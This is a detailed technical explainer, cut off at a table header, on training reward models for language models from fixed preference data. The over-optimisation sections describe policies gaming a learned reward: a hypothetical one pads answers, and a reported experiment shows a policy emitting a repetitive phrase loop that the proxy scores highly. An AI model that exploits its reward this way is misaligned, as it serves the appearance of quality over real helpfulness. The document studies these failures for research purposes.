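# Learning reward models for language models from fixed preference and demonstration data

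## What an offline reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score, r(x,y), for how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Developers use the score in place of a human judge, either to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model towards responses that score well. They fit an offline reward model to a fixed dataset of judgements or example answers and collect no more data during training.

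Developers need reward models because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text, which is not the same as answering a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with stray facts about legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training on human preferences, names George W. Bush, gives the dates in office and stops. Reinforcement learning can teach that difference, but it requires a reward to maximise. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action appends the next token (a word or part of one). Every component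 is known exactly except the reward. The rules of Go determine who won, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People can often tell a better one from a worse one, though, so developers infer the reward from data.

For some tasks a program can supply the reward instead, by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key. Lambert places learned rewards in the training stage that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences, and gives checkable tasks a separate reinforcement learning stage. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, likewise say learned rewards are needed for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify an answer. But training can also use both kinds of reward together. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes training on open-ended writing with a reward that adds a judge model's comparison of the response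 with a reference response to a bonus or penalty for each checkable instruction, such as a word limit, that the response meets or breaks. Developers of new models still build their own judges. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one, trained from Google's Gemma 4 26B, that outputs two helpfulness scores and a forced ranking.

### The data

Reward models learn from three kinds of data. Here is an example of each for the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

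| Kind | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | "Blot it, rinse in cold water, then wash with detergent" is better than "Put it in a hot wash" | The order of two responses, but not how far apart they are |
| Rating | "Put it in a hot wash" gets 1 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 | A level for one response, on a scale that raters may read differently |
| Demonstration | "Blot it, rinse in cold water, then wash with detergent", from an expert | One good response, and nothing about worse ones |

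Preference pairs are the most common type of training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the leading family of open reward models with a single-number output, used 26 million pairs. AI judges extended a smaller set of human labels to produce them. Rating datasets tend to be smaller and less complete. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses one with 569,000 samples, each rated on only some of 19 attributes.

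All of this data is noisy, and not because of a few careless annotators. The same paper looks at two datasets in which several people judged the same item and often disagreed, so no reward function can agree with all of the labels. In HelpSteer2, a set of ratings from 0 to 4, the helpfulness ratings span at least two points for 43% of responses. In MultiPref, a set of comparisons, some annotators prefer one response and others prefer the other in 46% of the pairs.

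### What "offline" excludes

An offline reward model is trained on a fixed dataset, with no new labels. In an online set-up, developers sample responses from the policy (the language model in training), have them judged, and refit the reward model on the results. An offline reward model doesn't get this correction, so as the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those in its dataset.

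Sampling from the policy without labelling the samples is a borderline case of offline learning. Sun and van der Schaar describe a stricter sense of offline, in which the learner does not know how its actions change the environment and cannot interact with it any further. That restriction makes sense for a robot but matters little for a language model, where each action just appends a token to the text and drawing another response takes only computing time. Judgements are scarcer, so a method that draws a million responses from the policy, say to contrast them with demonstrations, is still offline as long as nobody judges them. If the new responses are labelled, even by an AI judge, the method is online.

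### Two ways to use the reward

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the highest. The policy itself does not change. Even so, the responses that come out follow a different distribution from single draws, and researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The usual formula is

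KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula above by giving each response a rank u among all the responses the policy might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws gives the formula. For n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 256 it is about 4.55, so drawing sixteen times as many samples adds only 2.7 nats.

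Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. However large n grows, selection can at most make one output certain, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error depends on how often the same response comes up twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million. The formula is therefore close for long free-form answers but can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

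The other use changes the policy. Developers train it to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy (the model it started as) and β, or beta, sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there to preserve what the reference policy can already do. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

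where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Because of that exponential, the optimal policy is very sensitive to β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy favours the better one by e², or about 7.4 to 1. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05 in most of its training runs, which raises the odds to e²⁰, or roughly 485 million to 1. At that setting, an error of 0.1 in the reward shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum, but they push the policy towards it.

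### Three ways to go wrong

Overfitting means that the reward model has learned chance patterns in its training set that do not hold for new data. Miscalibration means that its predicted preference probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. For example, when it predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer a response, they actually prefer it either more often or less often than that. Over-optimisation happens later, when selection or training pushes the learned reward so high that true quality levels off or falls.

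A made-up example shows how a reward model can be over-optimised even when it is calibrated and has not overfitted. Suppose a dataset contains responses of 50 to 300 words. When two responses to a prompt differ by 100 words, annotators prefer the longer one 73% of the time, and when they differ by 200 words, 88% of the time. A reward model learns to give one point per 100 words. Under the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model), the probability of a preference is the sigmoid of the reward gap, so a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The reward model is therefore perfectly calibrated, both on its training pairs and on new pairs from the same source. A policy trained against this reward model learns to write 2,000-word responses, and its reward climbs to 20. If readers liked the longer answers because they were more complete, and everything past 400 words is padding, the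 policy's true quality is now lower than at the start. Testing on held-out pairs from the dataset would not have revealed this over-optimisation, because none of them contains a 2,000-word response.

Small changes to the example show the other failures separately. If the reward model gives one point per 25 words, it ranks every pair as before, so its accuracy is the same and best-of-n picks the same responses. But it now predicts preferences with 98% probability where annotators agree only 73% of the time, and since every reward is four times larger, KL-regularised training behaves as if β were a quarter of its nominal value. If responses with a semicolon happened to win all dozen comparisons they appeared in, and the reward model learned a bonus for semicolons, it would overfit, fitting the training pairs better and new pairs worse.

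### Proxy and gold rewards

To measure over-optimisation in an experiment, researchers need to know the true quality of responses far outside the dataset, and human labels at that scale are expensive. The standard workaround is to treat the scores of a stronger reward model, the gold reward, as the true quality and use them to label the training data. Researchers then train a weaker model, the proxy reward, on those labels and optimise the policy only against the proxy.

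Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a proxy reward model with 70 million in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. After long training against the proxy, their policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, and it responded with a loop of phrases about ensuring quality, compliance and integrity. The proxy scored this response at 7.1, while the gold model scored it at −0.9.

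The gold reward is itself a learned model with faults, and recent work does more to account for them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, after finding that the Qwen-based model scores Qwen's responses slightly higher than the Llama-based model does, by about 0.05 standard deviations. It also reports its main comparisons under each gold model separately and with a language model as judge. Agreement among the three makes a shared fault less likely but does not rule it out.

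### Accuracy and the RewardBench benchmarks

Most reward models are never tested against a gold model. Their developers instead report held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Random guessing gives 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RewardBench* that accuracy on older test sets has a ceiling of only 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so much.

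They built their benchmark to get past that ceiling. In each pair of responses, one is better for a reason a person can verify, such as working code against buggy code. The benchmark covers chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning, and counts the older test sets at half weight. The best model scored 89.0 in the original paper. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists leading scalar models, which output a single number, at 93 to 95, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement.

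High RewardBench scores have become less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training. Part of the problem is that benchmark prompts have leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of one popular training set had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

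Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. InternLM2-20B scores 90.2 on the original benchmark and 56.3 on RewardBench 2.

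The best scalar model on RewardBench 2 is still Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2025, at 84.1. The higher scores reported in 2026 come from language models that judge responses by written criteria. *Open Rubric System* reports 90.7 with an unmodified 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Only the text of the criteria was fitted to data, by an automatic search that refined it against about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. With the unrefined criteria, the same judge scores 85.4. *Skill-RM* (2026) raises a 27-billion-parameter judge's score from 81.1 to 85.0 with a library of criteria and checking tools. Yue and colleagues report 86.8, but they leave out the Ties subset, so their figure is not comparable.

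A strong general model is not a reliable judge without help. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the right response for 75 of 100 sampled prompts, with a margin of error of eight or nine points either way. Scalar models also remain competitive with judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a Skywork scalar model averaged 90.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for the paper's own criteria-based judge. The judge was clearly better on precise instructions (81.9 against 64.1) but clearly worse on safety.

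How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers did much worse, mainly when they came from a different base model than the policy. Best-of-n sampling only reorders responses from the starting policy, which is close to what the benchmark tests. PPO changes the policy's responses, and a test on fixed responses cannot show how the reward model will score the new ones.

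## Fitting a reward to pairwise comparisons

To fit a reward model to preference pairs, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still calls this the standard recipe. The language model turns each token of the prompt and response into a vector, and a final layer called the scalar head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's vector. Each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last vector reflects the whole response. Training and scoring don't use the head's outputs at earlier positions.

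### From two scores to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a positive strength, and item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters under which the labels in the dataset are most probable. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

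L = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so each training step raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − σ(gap).

| Reward gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Force |
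|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little further influence, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls an implicit form of hard-example mining. The gradients are largest for pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels, not for pairs with similar scores, as the guide says, and some of those labels are wrong. If the model correctly scores A three points above B but an annotator picks B by mistake, that label produces a gradient about 20 times as large as the correct label would.

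Suppose four annotators compare A and B, and three prefer A. At a gap of Δ, each vote for A pushes the gap up with force 1 − σ(Δ), and the vote for B pushes it down with force σ(Δ). The forces balance when 3(1 − σ(Δ)) = σ(Δ), which gives σ(Δ) = 3/4 and Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The predicted probability then equals the observed frequency. (If all four prefer A, no finite gap balances the votes, and Δ grows without limit.)

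Real datasets rarely have that many votes. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modelling with a chatbot arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can work with fewer because it computes every reward from the same parameters instead of estimating each score separately. A comparison of two responses therefore also affects the scores of similar ones, including responses that nobody has compared.

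Sun and colleagues proved that, if the true reward is smooth enough, the reward gaps fitted by a neural network on fixed text embeddings converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Gaps are harder to estimate for lopsided pairs, because a small error in the preference probability changes the gap more. Mistaking a 99% preference for a 98% one changes the gap by 0.70, while mistaking 76% for 75% changes it by only 0.05.

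### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to the reward leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged, because C(x) cancels in every reward gap. If a reward model gives 2 to an answer about wine stains and 5 to an answer about Australian history, we therefore can't conclude that the history answer is better. The labels only compare answers to the same prompt, so the difference may come from the network's initial weights and the way it generalises. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that because such scores are only relative, it is hard to set a threshold for an acceptable response.

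The offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. They also don't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because the factor exp(C(x)/β) is the same for every response and cancels against Z(x). But they cause problems when developers combine several reward models. Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 10 and 12, and the developers cautiously take the lower of the two scores for each response. The second model then has no influence, and A wins by 1 to 0. If each model's scores are first shifted to average zero, the lower scores are −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B wins.

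*Helping or Herding?* (2023) deals with this problem by adding a penalty to the loss:

η · (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))²

where η is a small positive number. This is reward centring. It need not change the gap, because a gap of 1.10 can become rewards of +0.55 and −0.55. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, gives an example weight of 0.01 and leaves the penalty off by default. It also describes the simpler practice of subtracting the model's average score, but that removes only one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) used the penalty in training a reward model for mathematical reasoning, and credits it with separating good solutions from bad ones more clearly.

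Centring is a convention and adds no information about quality. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another will both average about zero. Centred scores are comparable across prompts only if the pairs have similar average quality. Similar average quality is more plausible when every pair contains one correct and one wrong solution than when the pairs come from open-ended chat.

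### Using the strength of a preference

The standard loss treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. For the dataset described by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators also recorded whether the preferred response was slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3). Two variants of the loss use this number. With Δ for the reward gap, they are

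margin loss: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss: −m · log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, assumes that strength labels and rewards share a scale, so a "much better" response should score at least 3 points higher than the other. At a gap of exactly 3, the loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the gap, compared with about 0.05 for the standard loss. As a result, reward gaps no longer match how often annotators prefer one response to the other. If three of four annotators prefer A and the fourth prefers B, all with a margin of m = 2, the fitted gap is 2.71 instead of the 1.10 that the standard loss gives. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.71 implies a 94% probability of preferring A, although only 75% of the annotators did.

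The scaled loss assumes that strength works like extra votes, with one "much better" worth three "slightly better" votes, but it assumes nothing about the size of the gap. When all four annotators report the same strength, the fitted gap stays at ln 3. When three call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the votes cancel and the fitted gap is zero. The scaled loss was the most accurate of the three in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

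*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several other ways of widening the gap, such as a focal loss that puts extra weight on hard pairs, but defined its loss with the standard Bradley-Terry formula. Another variant divides the gap by a temperature T. This only makes the best-fitting rewards T times larger, which is equivalent to changing β.

### Testing the assumptions

The sigmoid formula is an assumption about how people judge. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions that produces it: every response has a true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every prompt and pair.

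If the biases are Gaussian, we get the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It agrees closely with Bradley-Terry for moderate preferences but differs for strong ones. The reward gap implied by a 99% preference is 4.2 times the gap implied by a 75% preference under Bradley-Terry, and 3.4 times under Thurstone's model. The size of a large reward gap therefore depends partly on an assumption about noise that cannot be checked on most datasets.

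The Bradley-Terry model also implies that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Careful judgements can break this rule when annotators use criteria that the reward model is not given.

### Hidden criteria and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such criteria hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. The example below uses numbers from one of the paper's proofs in a made-up scenario. Three responses answer the question "Why is my website slow?" Response A is a technical diagnosis, B is a plain checklist, and C is advice to call the hosting company.

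| Response | Value to programmers (60%) | Value to other owners (30%) | Value to owners who have tried the checklist (10%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average value and wins both of its comparisons by 60% to 40%. B loses to A but beats C by 90% to 10%. If every pair comes up equally often and C's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

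The Borda count, a rule from voting theory, explains this order. It is the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the set, where drawing the response itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, provided that all pairs come up equally often, the data are unlimited and the rewards can take any values. At the best fit, the forces described earlier balance, so the number of wins the model predicts for each response matches the number observed. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the response with more wins gets the higher reward. B wins so often against C that it gets a higher reward than A.

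The order of two responses can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. Deleting C puts A ahead of B by ln 1.5, or 0.41. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rejected response may come from the same policy, an earlier version of it, an adversarial generator or human writers. Under the Borda rule, the choice of source can also change how the reward model ranks the good responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this weakness is well known in voting theory, where Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Tactical voting can also work under the rule, since the programmers could put A first by claiming to prefer C to B.

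No other way of fitting comparisons can reliably recover the average value. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B's average value is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

Much disagreement is harmless, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the hidden influences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their average values. Random inattention meets this condition, but disagreement between a group that loves a response and another that finds it useless does not.

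The Borda theorem is also an idealisation. Many prompts in real datasets have only two responses, so votes are pooled across similar prompts by the network's generalisation, which the theorem does not describe. Nor do all pairs come up equally often. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a model that predicts the outcome of a robot's push, using a judge that picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to what happened. With unequally sampled pairs, the order of the best-fitting scores departed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. (The training also distorted the model's probabilities.)

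Hidden criteria measurably affect language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues took a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and relabelled half of it with GPT-3.5 so that the criterion could no longer be inferred from the prompt. They then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model. The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, but was useless for judging helpfulness. The one trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases.

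Their remedy was a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. Harmful but helpful answers got widely spread scores, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict for them. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of that spread cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The spread represents disagreement, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

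### Cycles and ties

A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each preference in the cycle then has a two-to-one majority. All three responses win equally often, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A model that takes both responses as input and outputs a preference probability could represent the cycle, but it would not give each response the single score that best-of-n sampling requires.

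*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ties as another limitation, since the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good". Developers can count a tie as half a vote for each response or leave it out, and this choice changes the fitted reward gap. Suppose three of ten annotators prefer A, one prefers B and six see no difference. Leaving out the ties gives a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Splitting them gives six votes to four and a gap of 0.41.

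Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two valid responses equal, so that they would look harder for small differences. Ties showed up as disagreement between annotators instead. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements, and for 22% of pairs the average rounded to zero. They dropped those pairs as unreliable, along with another 10% on which the judgements were too far apart. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88. Part of that increase comes from removing the contested pairs, the ones that could have trained the reward model to give two responses nearly equal rewards.

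### When only the order matters

Several of these faults concern the size of the reward gaps, but some uses, such as best-of-n sampling, need only the order of the responses. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model does not need accurate preference probabilities, and they propose a simpler method. They split up the pairs, label every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a prompt and a single response. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

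They compared this method with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A gold reward model labelled the comparisons, with added noise. The reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed text embeddings, and they were judged by how much best-of-500 sampling raised the gold reward. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At the disagreement rates usual in human data, these results favour the classifiers, at least for small reward models on fixed embeddings.

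The argument does not apply to training with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward gaps matters too. A classifier trained this way also does not avoid the Borda count, because it estimates how often a response beats its opponents, which is the Borda count when the opponents are drawn at random.

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts, which in principle would fix the offsets between prompts that same-prompt pairs leave undetermined. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better overall. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a noisy annotator mislabels fewer of these comparisons. But the annotator in these experiments was a gold reward model, which scores all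 answers on one scale. If it was trained on same-prompt pairs, its own offsets between prompts are arbitrary. Human annotators would have to decide whether an answer about wine stains is better than an answer about tax law, and the experiments did not test whether they can do so consistently.

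## Overfitting to a fixed set of comparisons

Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label. If annotators prefer one response by three votes to one, the best-fitting reward gap Δ is ln 3. With a single label, there is no vote for the other response, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, whether the annotator was certain or picked at random.

In practice the gap stays finite, partly because the gradient on it shrinks as it grows. If gradient descent moves one gap on its own in small steps, the gap takes time Δ + e^Δ − 1 to grow from zero to Δ. That is about 8 for a gap of 2, 58 for a gap of 4 and 408 for a gap of 6. Shared parameters also limit gaps. If polite answers beat blunt ones in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the 300 losses limit the reward model's bonus for politeness. But a model with billions of parameters can also learn features that occur in only one pair, such as an unusual surname.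 No other label limits the bonus for that surname, and more training makes it larger.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that a reward model's loss on unseen pairs can start to rise after one full pass (epoch) through the training data.

### Why rarely seen responses get extreme rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reproduce the problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with a three-armed bandit, a toy setting with three options in which the model learns nothing about one option from data on another. The options are responses A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C.

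The thousand comparisons put the estimated reward gap between A and B close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. C's reward depends on a single comparison with A. A wins it with probability 0.73, in which case C's best-fitting reward is infinitely far below A's. If C wins instead, which has probability 0.27, its best-fitting reward is infinitely far above A's. A policy that maximises the reward then always gives response C, even though the data contain ample evidence that A is good and almost none about C.

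Infinite reward gaps require unanimous labels, which become rare as labels accumulate. When the true preference is 73%, two labels agree 61% of the time, five labels 21% of the time and twenty labels about 0.2% of the time. The most extreme rewards therefore go to the responses with the fewest labels, and optimisation then selects those that won by chance. If the dataset had twenty responses like C, each compared once with A, the chance that at least one beat A would be 99.8%.

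The rewards converge to the true ones if the number of comparisons grows for every pair, so the problem comes from combining this loss with uneven data. The bandit example also leaves out a real reward model's ability to generalise between responses. It applies best to features that are rare in the dataset and the model can detect.

### Softening the labels

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with a lower number, such as 0.9. The loss becomes

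L = −0.9 · log σ(Δ) − 0.1 · log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.9. The best gap is then ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. (The squared loss of IPO, a method for training a policy directly on preferences, also gives each pair a finite target.)

Smoothing understates preferences that really are near-unanimous. If a share p of annotators prefer one response to another, the smoothed fit predicts 0.1 + 0.8p, so a true 99% preference becomes 89% and the reward gap shrinks from 4.60 to 2.11. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then favours the better of two otherwise equally likely responses by 68 to 1 instead of 9,801 to 1. This matters when the worse response is dangerous and nearly everyone rejects it. Smoothing also applies the same correction to a pair with one label as to a pair with a thousand. In the bandit, if C wins its only comparison, its smoothed reward is still 2.2 above A's,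 and C still comes first. A Beta prior instead makes a smaller correction as labels accumulate.

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, lets the reward model decide how much to soften each label. Training starts with ordinary labels of 1 and 0. In each epoch the algorithm first updates the model's weights using the current labels, then moves every label y towards the model's own prediction:

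new y = (1 − s) · y + s · σ(Δ)

where s is a step size between 0 and 1. With s = 0.7, if the model predicts 60% for a pair labelled 1, the new label is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. If the next epoch raises the prediction to 65%, the label falls again, to 0.67.

For a pair with many comparisons, the reward gap comes to match the observed frequency before the labels have moved much. A single comparison barely moves C's reward, so the model keeps predicting about 50% and the label drifts towards 0.5, where it stops changing the reward. C's reward therefore stays close to its starting value. This works only if the labels move more slowly than the rewards of common responses and faster than those of rare ones.

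Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the test loss fell until it levelled off. A small policy trained against the standard reward models was over-optimised within a few thousand steps, but when it was trained against the smoothed ones, its gold reward kept rising. These models are very small by current standards, and the gold model's simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human labels do not.

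The method has to be stopped carefully, because if it runs indefinitely, the labels of well-studied pairs drift too, and the only stable state is one where all rewards are equal. The researchers used a large validation set to choose the best checkpoint and returned to it at the end of each epoch. They also tried weighting each pair's loss by the model's confidence instead of changing its label. That version can settle at the true rewards, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary tests. Changing the labels also makes rare comparisons lose their influence, even when their original labels are right.

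### One epoch or several

The usual, simpler remedy is to stop after one epoch. Zhu and colleagues show why this works in the bandit. If all rewards start equal, after one gradient step each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A gets about 462, B about −462, and C either 1 or −1, so C cannot come first. But these rewards also depend on how often a response appeared. A response that wins 60 of 100 comparisons scores 20, while one that wins all 10 of its comparisons scores 10.

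*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on the language model of that name, describes the same problem in a production system. Its reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch. Cohere therefore trains in two stages. The first is a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second uses about 350,000 better pairs. Gold-standard pairs are labelled 0.999, gold-standard ties 0.5, and the rest get a value based on the strength of the human preference or on an ensemble. A label of 0.999 allows a reward gap of 6.9, so the model can still score a clearly preferred response well above the other, but using this label requires knowing which pairs deserve it.

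Malik and colleagues, on the other hand, trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and found that more than one can help. The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Doubling every reward gap leaves accuracy unchanged, but if the model ranks a pair wrongly by 1 point, doubling raises that pair's loss from 1.31 to 2.13. A second epoch can therefore raise the loss without lowering accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with summaries of Reddit posts, standard training lowered test accuracy only slightly, yet the policies trained on the two kinds of reward model differed significantly in gold reward.

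### Preserving the language model's features

Another way to reduce overfitting, besides softening the labels, is to protect the features that the reward model uses to make predictions. The scalar head starts with random weights, so early training adjusts the language model's internal vectors to suit a random head and can damage the information they already encode. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called GRM, which keeps the original next-token output layer alongside the scalar head. Both layers use the same vectors, and the training loss is a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and a text-generation loss. In the most reliable version, the text-generation loss raises the probability of the preferred response, much as supervised fine-tuning does. The vectors must therefore stay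 useful for generating text, which should make them less likely to encode features that fit only a few pairs.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test, with held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. The other two tests use prompts and responses from different sources.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
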